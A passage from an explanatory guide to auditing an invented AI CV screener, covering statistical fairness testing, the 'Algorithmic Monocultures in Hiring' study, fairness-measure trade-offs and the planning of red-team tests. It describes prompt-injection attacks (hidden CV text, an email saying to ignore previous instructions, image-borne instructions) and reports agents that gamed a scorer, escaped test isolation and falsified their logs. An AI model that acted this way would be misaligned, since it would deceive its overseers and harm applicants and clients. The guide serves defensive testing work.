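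Suppose the auditor has only 40 finance applicants from each group, and the screener selects 20 from group A and 14 from group B. The impact ratio is still 0.70, but $z$ falls to about 1.4, so the result isn't significant and the screener passes. That doesn't show that the screener treats the groups equally, because with so few applicants the 95% confidence interval for the gap in selection rates runs from 36 percentage points in group A's favour to 6 in group B's.

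If the true rates are 50% and 35%, the auditor needs about 170 applicants per group for an 80% chance of a significant result. The company's first test used 1,000 past applications. If one in ten was for finance, as in the training data, the test included only about 50 finance applicants per group, even if the two groups were the same size. The auditor should calculate the required sample size before testing and collect more applications for any job that has too few.

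### What 4.2 million applications showed

A similar pattern occurred in real hiring. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022 in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). A company called pymetrics had screened all the applicants using online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random profiles in its database. The model then scored each applicant and either recommended them or didn't. The researchers treated a missing recommendation as a rejection, because positions received 2,404 applications on average and recruiters could not have read them all.

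Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 times the highest, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published aggregate results that also met the rule.

Bommasani and colleagues then separately tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They could test 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants, and 136 (17.6%) had both an impact ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap.

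Some of those 136 are probably false alarms. In a fair system, each test would have about a one in forty chance of a significant result against a given group, so 772 tests would produce about 19 by luck, though not all with a ratio below 0.8. Comparing each group with whichever group did best raises the risk further. The researchers corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which starts from each test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if chance alone were at work. The method ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank $k$ at which

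$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{m}$$

It then accepts the first $k$ results as findings. On average, no more than 5% of these should be false, which limits the audit's own false discovery rate. After the correction, 82 positions (10.6%) remained, of which at most about four would be false alarms on average.

The corrected figure is the better estimate of how common the problem was. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figure may be just as relevant to enforcing the law, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. A pre-launch auditor should look again at every job that fails the uncorrected test, because a second look takes little effort.

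The positions that showed adverse impact against Black applicants received 39,986 applications from them, or 25.87% of all applications that Black people submitted. Of all Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one such position. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) mistakenly gives the 26% as a share of applicants rather than applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of the tested positions showed adverse impact after correction, and these received 14.74% of Asian people's applications. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most selected group in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

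Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham that the pattern was roughly like a model selecting too many people from a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Combining results even across similar jobs usually hid the pattern. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which passes, but 8 of the 48 positions failed after correction.

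Analyzing race and sex together made adverse impact look even more common. Only 0.56% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on women, while 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of that increase comes from the method, because each group's selection rate is compared with the highest group's rate, which tends to rise when applicants are divided into more groups.

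Race was missing for about 60% of the study's applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low as a result, because they could not count affected people who had not stated their race and had to leave out positions where too few applicants had stated theirs. But the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't. The researchers also had no measure of who would have done the job well and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Their results therefore don't establish that any employer broke the law. They also don't show how often software that reads CVs has the same problem, since pymetrics used games.

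The level at which an auditor adds up the results can decide whether a system passes. New York City's law on AI hiring tools doesn't specify that level. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's rules let a vendor give an auditor data pooled from several employers, and the official worked example seems to merge different positions. Pooling the invented screener's results in this way would give an impact ratio of 1.00.

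### When the same people lose every time

A rejection matters more if other employers' software rejects the same person. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If each application had independently had that chance of rejection, about 3% of people ($0.418^4$) would have been rejected all four times. The researchers also made a more exact comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and rejections still coincided more often than chance would explain.

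Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 21 people) got no recommendation. The result for four applications is stronger evidence because it covers 35,712 people.

One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against them everywhere they applied through pymetrics in that time. The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company, though few people applied to two employers that used the same model.

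Another possible reason is that some applicants suited fewer jobs. To explore this, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. Each of the 939 people with complete results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But nobody applies for every job. When the researchers simulated applications to a more realistic set of positions, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

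Bommasani and colleagues also looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections coincided about as often as chance predicts. They suggest that the excess of shared rejections may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor. The comparison is weakened by the experiment's design, which made the fictional applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in quality, which could make their rejections coincide more often than chance predicts even if every employer used different software.

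In *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that fairness at each decision isn't enough if one test controls access to many opportunities. They imagine a society in which a single contest decides who may become a warrior, the only valued role. Even if the contest were fair and everybody had the same training, people with other talents would have no way to succeed. On this view, an auditor should ask how many employers will use the screener, and whether an applicant it rejects has another way to reach a recruiter.

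### Why an earlier audit of pymetrics found no problem

In the summer of 2020, Wilson, Ghosh and other outside researchers audited pymetrics to check whether it tested its models against the four-fifths rule before deployment, as it claimed. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* reports that they examined the code and documents for seven completed models, and the full training and test data for one of them. They found that pymetrics did run the test and that its code did not use race or sex to train the models. They then altered the training data to try to get a biased model past the test, but could not.

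The company funded the audit, and some of its employees coauthored the paper. To guard against bias, Wilson and colleagues received the money as a grant to their university before they delivered their findings, kept their tests secret from the company, and had the final say over the text.

Scope explains more of the difference between the two studies than money does. Before deployment, pymetrics tested each model on a reference group of past players, typically more than 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each protected group. Bommasani and colleagues examined the people who actually applied for each job. A model can select two groups at equal rates in the reference group but at unequal rates among applicants for a particular job, because different people apply for different jobs. Wilson and colleagues recognised this risk and could not rule it out. Pymetrics said that it retested its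 models on real applicants and replaced those that failed, but the audit did not cover that process.

Seven models is also a very small sample. If 10.6% of models have a problem, seven chosen at random will all be free of it about 46% of the time ($0.894^7$). And the auditors had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women.

The audit was a good test of the question it was designed for, but a client could easily have taken "passed" to mean that the models treated real applicants fairly. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which examined early audits of hiring software, argues that audits alone will not produce accountability. For the invented screener, the auditor should at least use past applicants for the same job at the same client, and name that population next to every result.

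### Why fairness measures conflict

Auditors also have to choose between measures that cannot all be equal. Jain and colleagues describe three positions on what fairness requires: equal selection rates, equal error rates, or predictions that mean the same thing for every group. Suppose the invented screener, back at its original threshold, has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 8% for two other groups, C and D. They differ only in their base rate, the share of applicants who are suitable:

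| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Suitable and selected | 80 | 40 |
| Unsuitable and selected | 72 | 76 |
| Selection rate | 15.2% | 11.6% |
| Share of selected applicants who are suitable | 52.6% | 34.5% |

Groups C and D have identical error rates, but a selected applicant from group C is much more likely to be suitable than one from group D. The share of selected applicants who are suitable is the *predictive value*, which is 1 minus the false discovery rate. The screener also fails the four-fifths rule, because its impact ratio is 0.76, below the 0.8 threshold; $z$ is about 2.4.

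Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that such a conflict is unavoidable. Let $b$ be a group's base rate, $t$ the sensitivity, $f$ the false positive rate and $v$ the predictive value. Suitable people whom the system selects make up a share $bt$ of the group, and unsuitable people whom it selects make up $(1-b)f$, so

$$v = \frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f}$$

Solving for the false positive rate gives

$$f = t \times \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-v}{v}$$

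If two groups have the same $t$ and $v$ but different base rates, only the middle term differs. The false positive rates must then differ too, unless the system selects no suitable people ($t = 0$) or no unsuitable ones ($v = 1$). To raise group D's predictive value to 52.6% at the same sensitivity, the screener would have to select only 36 of the group's unsuitable applicants instead of 76. That would lower group D's false positive rate to 3.8%, while group C's stayed at 8%.

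Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that of the people with a score of 0.3, for instance, 30% are suitable in each group. A group's average score then equals its base rate. If suitable people have an average score of $x$ and unsuitable people an average of $y$,

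$$b = bx + (1-b)y \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = (1-x) \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

If two groups have different base rates, $x$ and $y$ can each have the same value in both groups only when $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0, which means that the system predicts perfectly.

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was partly about which measure to compare across groups. ProPublica objected that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of White defendants. The tool's maker replied that its scores had similar predictive value for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

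### What the conflict does not excuse

These proofs apply only to certain combinations of measures, though a company might cite them to explain away any gap an auditor finds. Sensitivity can be equal across groups whatever the base rates are, so the proofs don't explain why the screener found 20% of suitable applicants who had taken a career break and 95% of the others.

The proofs also concern exact equality, and a more accurate system can bring the groups' measures much closer together. If the screener's sensitivity rose to 95% and its false positive rate fell to 1%, the gap in predictive value between groups C and D would shrink from 18 percentage points to 8.

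Base rates also depend on the labels. If past recruiters had wrongly rejected 50 suitable people in group D, both groups would really have 100 suitable applicants, and base rates would no longer make the measures conflict. The auditor should therefore check the labels for each group before accepting a difference in base rates as real. The health program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used cost as its label for need, which made one group seem to need less.

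Which measure should take priority can't be decided mathematically, so a company has to decide which mistakes matter most and write down the reason before testing. If it waits for the results, it can usually find at least one measure that looks good. A company could equalise one measure by setting a different cutoff score for each group, but US law forbids employers to do this by race or sex.

### When nobody knows which group people belong to

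All of these comparisons require information about people's groups, which companies often lack. In 2020 pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues that over 75% of players completed its voluntary questions about race and sex. But employers could decide whether pymetrics asked those questions, and only about 40% of the applicants in Bommasani and colleagues' data had stated their race.

The auditor can check whether the people who answered are typical in at least one respect, their selection rate, because the screener's decisions are on record for everybody. If the screener selected 50% of the people who answered and 30% of those who didn't, the answers would be a poor guide to how it treats applicants as a whole.

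Guessing the missing information from names or addresses is risky, because wrong guesses tend to hide differences between groups. Suppose the auditor guesses group membership for the finance applicants and gets it wrong for 20% of each group. The people labelled A would be 80% from group A and 20% from group B, so their selection rate would be $0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 35\% = 47\%$. The rate for those labelled B would be 38%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.81, and the screener would pass. Bommasani and colleagues had no names to work from and did not guess the missing information.

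It is better to ask applicants directly, explain the purpose, and store the answers where neither recruiters nor the screener can see them. In the EU, this used to be legally difficult for many companies because the AI Act's exception for using sensitive data to find bias covered only providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus extends that exception to AI models and systems more widely, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Companies must still meet the Act's conditions, such as considering synthetic data first.

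Synthetic applicants are a poor substitute here because their selection rate doesn't show how the screener treats real applicants. Paired tests, in which the auditor changes only the name on a CV, need no group data, but they can't detect a disadvantage that comes from career breaks or job histories.

Orrick points out that the amendment permits companies to look for bias but doesn't require them to. Article 10 will separately require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias, starting in December 2027 for the CV screener. Until then, the invented company could avoid finding the gap in finance by not asking applicants about their group, so the client should make the comparison for each job a condition of the contract.

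## Setting the scope of adversarial testing

Results for separate groups are still averages over past cases, so they can miss a failure that is very rare or that nobody has yet tried to cause. Suppose the invented CV screener shows a recruiter another applicant's bank details once in every 10,000 CVs. A test on 1,000 random applications would miss this about nine times in ten ($0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90$), but a client that screens 50,000 CVs a year would see it about five times a year. Such a test is even less likely to reveal that the screener follows instructions hidden in a CV. The client's past applicants were writing for human recruiters, so their CVs probably contain no instructions to an AI model, and the test would find no problem even if the screener followed such instructions every time.

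Raji and colleagues define adversarial testing, for their audit procedure SMACTR, as imitating what a hostile person might do or pushing the system into unusual situations to find failures that are very unlikely but severe. Testers write inputs for this purpose instead of drawing them at random, so if 20 of 100 attempts succeed, they have learned that the failure exists and how to cause it, but not how often it will happen in normal use.

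Image recognition researchers use "adversarial" more narrowly, to describe changing pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model misidentifies the picture. Raji and colleagues distinguish their testing from this but consider the two complementary. Their testing can use ordinary inputs, such as a combination of sex and ethnicity that the system handles worse than either characteristic alone would suggest.

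Ordinary inputs also seem to be what real attackers use. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team, which plays the part of attackers and ordinary users. Basic techniques often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. Optimised attacks also typically need full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. In an earlier study the paper cites, researchers examined 100 web pages that had evaded a detector of fraudulent sites and found tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching a logo. Testers of the CV screener should therefore try white text on a white page before anything more sophisticated.

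### From the failure list to a test plan

Only some failures on the list need adversarial testing. The auditor of the invented screener can measure the problem with career breaks by comparing sensitivity, and can look for copied decisions by getting second opinions on the labels. Biased scores for names, exposed personal data and hidden text are better suited to it, because testing for them requires inputs that the past applications don't include. Hidden text ranked last, but its severity rating was a guess, and testing for it takes little work.

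Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways somebody could cause it. For each attack, Microsoft's team records the system, the person the testers are imitating, the techniques, the weakness that made the attack possible and the result. The person they imitate can be an ordinary user who means no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when such a user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

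The plan also needs a realistic assumption about access. A tester who can read the source code may find weaknesses that no applicant could exploit, while a tester with less access than a real attacker may miss serious ones. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 104 research papers and found no agreement on how much access to assume. In some papers the attacker could only type prompts, while in others the attacker could tamper with the training data.

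The same survey shows why testers should define failure in advance. Of the papers, 69 covered only harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Just 19 covered only harms that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information. For the screener, one leaked phone number is clearly a failure, but somebody has to decide how large a difference in scores between names counts as one.

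A plan for the three failures might look like this (all details are invented):

| | Instructions hidden in a CV | Different scores for different names | Disclosure of another applicant's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might cause it | An applicant, or an agency acting for one | Any applicant, just by giving a name | A careless recruiter, or an applicant who hides a request in a CV |
| Their access | Can upload files but can't see scores | Can upload files but can't see scores | A recruiter's normal login, or uploads only |
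| Part under test | File converter, model and threshold together | The same, then the model alone if scores differ | The whole product, including its database |
| What counts as failure | An instruction lifts an unsuitable CV over the threshold in at least two of three runs, and harmless hidden text doesn't | Average scores for two groups of names differ by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 | One detail reaches one person with no right to see it |
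| Attempts | 20 CVs × 10 wordings × 5 hiding places = 1,000 files, plus 100 files with harmless text | 200 CVs × 8 names × 5 runs = 8,000 runs | 5,000 automated requests, then four days' work by two testers |
| Who judges | A program compares scores, and recruiters confirm that the CVs are unsuitable | A program calculates the gap, and an outside auditor repeats the calculation | A program searches the output, and a privacy specialist checks matches and a random sample of the rest |
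| When testing stops | After all the files | After all the runs | When the budget runs out, or at once if a real person's data appear |

**Hidden instructions.** Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a similar attack on an assistant that summarises emails. A scammer sends an email containing a hidden instruction to ignore previous instructions and show the user a malicious link. This can work because language models often struggle to distinguish their developer's instructions from text they are only supposed to process, such as an email or a CV.

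The testers use unsuitable CVs because a suitable one might pass without a hidden instruction. The 100 files with harmless hidden text show whether the instruction itself raised the score or any extra text would have. The system fails the test if a single attack succeeds, but the testers still run every file because the engineers need to know which hiding places work.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise matching attacks to what the model can do. A large model may understand instructions written in an encoding such as base64, which turns text into what looks like random characters. A smaller model may not, in which case testing it with encoded attacks would waste time. Testers can check by asking the screener's model to decode a harmless sentence.

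The tests should include some honest applicants too. Somebody who tests chatbots might quote a well-known attack in a CV as an example of past work. The screener shouldn't favor that person because of the quotation, and a filter that blocks suspicious text shouldn't reject them for it.

**Names.** The testers check whether the screener, with nobody attacking it, consistently treats CVs differently when only the name changes. They use two names for each of four combinations of sex and ethnicity, so they can detect a penalty that affects, for example, only women from one ethnic group. People who know the client's country should choose the names, because a name associated with a group there may not be associated with any group elsewhere. Many of the 200 CVs should score close to the threshold, where a small difference can change the decision.

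Each CV needs several runs because a generative model can give different answers to the same input. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their sex, ran each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The plan for the screener has only five runs per CV and name, but it covers 200 CVs. The testers must complete all 8,000 runs, because if they could stop whenever the gap looked small, they might stop when it was small only by chance.

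Suppose the screener also writes a short summary of each CV for the recruiter. To test whether it discloses one applicant's details in another's summary, the company adds 50 invented applicants to a copy of the database, each with a made-up phone number and address. If one of those numbers appears in someone else's summary, a program can recognise it immediately, and the leak exposes no real person's details.

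These planted records can reveal leaks from the database but not from the model's memory, because the model never trained on them. To check for leaks from memory, a program can compare the summaries with the 12,000 real applications used in training, without showing the matches to the testers. A match would contain a real person's data, so the testers would stop, secure the record and tell whoever is responsible for privacy.

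Bullwinkel and colleagues say that developers must assume a language model will output any private information in its input if that input also includes untrusted text. If the screener gives the model other applicants' CVs for comparison, the company should therefore stop doing that, whatever the test finds. Microsoft's team once extracted private user data by using prompts in less common languages to discover the names of internal functions, then hidden instructions to make the system write a script that ran those functions. A tester who tried only one request at a time could easily have missed this attack.

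### Testing the model or the whole product

Testing the model alone is quicker and makes it easier to compare several models before buying one. But different products built on the same model can be vulnerable to very different attacks. Microsoft's team found a serious weakness in a video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made file and potentially reach the service's internal resources. The weakness was not in the model, and the developers fixed it by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network. The screener's file converter could have a similar weakness.

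A model's response can also depend on the form of the input. Another model that Microsoft's team tested usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the testers placed the same kind of instructions over an image. If the screener accepts scanned CVs, the testers should put hidden instructions in scans as well as in text files.

The auditor should still judge the whole product and use tests of the model to explain failures. According to Feffer and colleagues, OpenAI and Mozilla were among the organisations that recommended testing both the model and the whole product when NIST asked for comments.

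### Choosing the testers and their instructions

Feffer and colleagues also examined six public cases of red teaming, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The testers were handpicked experts, members of the public or other language models. Members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, which could leave harder attacks untested. Experts usually had more time, and in two cases testing lasted six or seven months before release. But whoever picks the experts influences which risks they look for.

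The three tests of the screener need different people. A security specialist is the best choice to test hidden instructions, and recruiters know what a colleague in a hurry might type. Former applicants can suggest names, unusual careers and honest CVs that look suspicious. The company should pay them and give them more than an afternoon. None of the six cases combined a large public group with open-ended instructions and generous resources, so there is little evidence on how much such a group would find.

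Automation makes it practical to run the large number of tests in the plan. Microsoft's team developed PyRIT, a free tool that can produce variations of a prompt, convert it into different encodings, carry out an attack over several turns and score the answers. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) consider manual testing too slow and expensive to do often. They add that testing has to be repeated, especially when the application's structure changes, which favours automated tests.

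Automated testing is limited by the program that judges the answers. In the cases that Feffer and colleagues examined, language models tested other models with the help of classifiers trained on existing collections of offensive text, which cover only certain kinds of offence. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models can reliably judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. They also don't expect automation to replace people in deciding which risks matter or recognising new kinds of harm. For the screener, a specialist could write the ten instructions and a program could turn them into 1,000 files.

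People who test systems for violent or abusive content may see a lot of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers need mental health support and the freedom to stop when they have had enough. Testing a CV screener is unlikely to expose people to much of this material, but testing a social media moderation system would.

The company must also decide how closely to direct the testers. Detailed scripts make results comparable, and testers can repeat them after a repair. But a script covers only failures that somebody has already imagined. Open-ended testing can reveal others, though Feffer and colleagues warn that without instructions testers may find problems with little relevance to real use. If the company has ten days of testers' time, it could spend seven on scripted tests and three on free exploration. Any new failure the testers find while exploring would go on the failure list and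 get its own scripted test in the next round.

### Keeping the tests contained

A test that tries to make a system misbehave can do harm if it succeeds, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to agents looking for ways to trick the program that scored them. Because of a mistake in the evaluation, many had received impossible tasks. The agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other on the internal service they all used to install software.

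Any service that several test runs share can let the system under test escape isolation, even if the service's purpose is harmless. Testers should also store the logs where the system can't change them, because some agents worked out how to make their logs show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Before testing, testers should check that each task has a legitimate solution.

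SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI afterwards required stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. It also rearranged its networks so that breaking into one such job would not be enough to reach the internet or internal systems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts the process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm. A time limit like this is useful because it settles in advance what to do when staff are unsure.

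Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for relying on a judgement made at the start of the test. He told Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, that a long task can create new risks as it runs, so testers should reassess whether to continue each time the system gains a new ability or tool. This is a good reason to plan several checkpoints for tests of any system that acts on its own.

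The invented screener only reads and scores documents, so its tests are much easier to contain. The testers should work on a separate copy that can't connect to the client's live database or email applicants. One named person should have the authority and the technical means to stop all testing. Afterwards the company should delete the 1,100 files used in the hidden-text test, or somebody may train the next version on them and spoil the test.

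The company should also warn the supplier of the language model. Thousands of attack prompts could look like misuse, and the supplier might suspend the account, as Anthropic did to the start-up Belo without warning. A suspension would interrupt the audit, and if the live product used the same account, it would stop working too.

### Standards for testing and the duty in the AI Act

In November 2025 ISO, the international standards organisation, published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a general guide to testing AI systems. According to ISO (2025), the guide applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI and bases the choice of suitable tests on a system's risks. This approach is close to working from a failure list, so an auditor could reasonably cite the guide as the basis for the plan.

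ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, a more specific document on red teaming, does not yet seem to be available. ISO registered the project on 15 April 2025 and intends the document to cover how to identify risks, plan and conduct tests, and report findings for all types of AI system. In August 2026, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a page from the German standards body DIN, still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage at which ISO has agreed to write a document but has not published one. A company that says its red teaming follows this standard should have to explain which draft it means.

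Singapore has proposed another part, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for systems that generate text from text prompts. ISO's committee on AI considered the proposal at a meeting in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). ISO says that the new part will include red teaming and build on part 7, and that a working group has prepared a draft. It would be relevant to the screener's summaries.

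The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a security standard for AI, EN 304 223, on 15 January 2026. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to retirement. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) lists poisoned training data and indirect prompt injection among the threats it addresses. Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a CV. But ETSI wrote the standard for cybersecurity, so a company that follows it still needs a separate test for unequal treatment of names.

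The EU's AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classifies as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of these models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses such risks in models it has released and, in some cases, in models it uses only internally, where the risk is that they might get around human oversight.

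The duty falls on the developer of the general-purpose model, so testing done under it won't show the screener's maker whether a hidden sentence can get an unsuitable applicant an interview. The maker will have to meet Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist manipulation but doesn't prescribe how to test them. A detailed testing plan is the maker's best evidence that it took that requirement seriously.

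### Whether a written scope answers the charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk of generative AI comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. All six cases they examined revealed problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half of the cases included public examples of the testers' findings, and none included the full cost. It was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems.

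The criticism is narrower than the phrase suggests. Feffer and colleagues relied on public reports and acknowledge that companies may do more in private. They also found that red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The release of every model doesn't prove that the tests were useless, because a developer can fix a fault before release. But if the developer publishes neither the finding nor the fix, outsiders can't tell a good fix from none at all.

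Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions to ask before, during and after the tests. The plan for the screener answers many of the questions for the first two stages, including who the imagined attacker is, what access the testers have and how much risk is acceptable. This addresses much of the complaint that red teaming is too vague. If the company has written down that one leaked phone number is a failure, it can't easily dismiss such a leak later as an edge case.

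But the plan doesn't specify who must fix each failure, how anyone will check the repair or who can read the findings. The company should add these details before testing starts, along with a consequence, such as delaying the launch until the testers have repeated any failed test and the screener has passed it. Feffer and colleagues want every report to cover at least the resources used, whether the tests met their stated goals, the repairs that followed and any other relevant evaluations.

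A written scope can also give false assurance if the company chooses tests it expects to pass. For example, it could try white text in one file format, find that its filter removes the text, and announce that the screener resists hidden instructions. An outside auditor should therefore approve the plan before testing and compare it with the failure list. The final report should name the significant risks that nobody tested, as Feffer and colleagues recommend.

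Feffer and colleagues cite an older objection to making red teaming part of an audit at all. Wood and Duggan wrote that red teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible weaknesses. An engineer who knows of a flaw may well keep quiet if mentioning it could delay the launch. The company can reduce this problem by asking engineers for known weaknesses while it is writing the failure list, and by treating the flaws they report as repairs to schedule instead of failed tests.

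## Running adversarial tests and reading the results

Testers usually start by hand, trying one input at a time and following up anything odd. Suppose a tester of the example CV screener hides a sentence in a CV. The score doesn't change, but the screener's summary for the recruiter now includes a forklift licence that the CV never mentions. This failure wasn't on the list, and a recruiter might interview the applicant because of it.

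A single odd output needs further testing because it may not recur. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of attack prompts. Some described attacks that worked once and then failed, or worked on one model but not on another. The tester should therefore run the CV repeatedly, both with and without the hidden sentence. If the false licence appears in 6 of 20 runs with the sentence and in none of 20 without it, the sentence is very probably the cause.

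To make the finding repeatable, the tester saves the file, the full output, the settings, and the versions of the screener and its language model, and writes down what counts as a failure. Without the version numbers, the company couldn't tell later whether its own fix had worked or the supplier had changed the model.

### Widening the search

Once testers find a failure, a program can turn it into hundreds of tests by changing the CV, the wording, the hiding place or the false qualification. But having many files doesn't guarantee variety. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that most entries in BeaverTails, a widely used dataset of harmful questions, reworded the same few actions. Another interviewee found similar repetition in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. Testers should therefore report how many kinds of attack they tried as well as how many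 files they used.

Ten of the 22 interviewees had reused existing datasets, which made their results easier to compare with earlier work. They usually adopted the datasets' definitions of harm too, though one removed 100 prompts because he disagreed with the dataset's definition of copyright violation. People who built their own datasets had to define harm themselves. One team working on stigma kept only the examples that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.

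Of the 22, 19 tested only single messages, although some attacks work only over several turns. None had worked on red teaming with specialists from outside computer science. Most were academics and only three worked in industry, so companies' practice may differ. A ready-made set of chatbot attacks would be a poor starting point for testing the CV screener, because applicants want interviews and have little reason to ask it how to do something illegal.

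AI can also help people search for failures. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 students, most of them new to red teaming, to make a shopping assistant fail. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. About half started with the agents.

The students' average success rate rose from 4.0% of attempts without help to 14.2% with it, although 35 of them never succeeded either way. With help, the average student also tried 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5. But as a group, the students tried every kind on the researchers' list even without help, so suggestions may help a small team more than a large crowd.

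Even the attacks that students wrote themselves worked more often when suggestions were available (12.9% vs. 4.4%), perhaps because the students had picked up new ideas. But six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, and one noticed that he had started to write in the same style. A company can reduce this risk by having testers explore alone before turning on the suggestions.

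### How human and automated judges err

Some tests don't need a judge. A program can check whether hidden text lifts a CV over the threshold by comparing two numbers. Deciding whether a summary gives an applicant undeserved credit is harder, because somebody has to compare the summary's meaning with the CV.

The simplest automated judge searches for keywords. It would wrongly flag a summary that said "no forklift licence" and miss one that said "qualified to operate lifting equipment". A language model can recognise both meanings, but several people interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had found such judges unreliable or expensive. One reported that the same prompt could get different scores at different times. Another warned that researchers rarely check how good a judge is before relying on it.

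Some outputs are hard to classify. A model may refuse a request and then comply later in the same response, or answer a dangerous question with information too inaccurate to use. Testers need a written rule for such cases, or two judges will count them differently.

Most interviewees trusted people more than programs to check results, but only eight had used people for this, and most reported no particular criteria for choosing them. Human judges can also lack the relevant knowledge. One researcher struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

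People also tend to accept what a program suggests. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the AI detector flagged a failure in 275 of 310 attempted attacks, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those 275. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. Only 51 of the 310 attempts counted as successful, so at least 224 of the flags were on unsuccessful attempts. Some of these may have been real failures of a kind the student wasn't looking for, but students also complained that the detector flagged harmless answers.

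The students saw the detector's result before recording their own judgments, so nobody knows what they would have decided without it. Their 96% agreement with the detector is therefore weak evidence that it was right.

### Measuring agreement between judges

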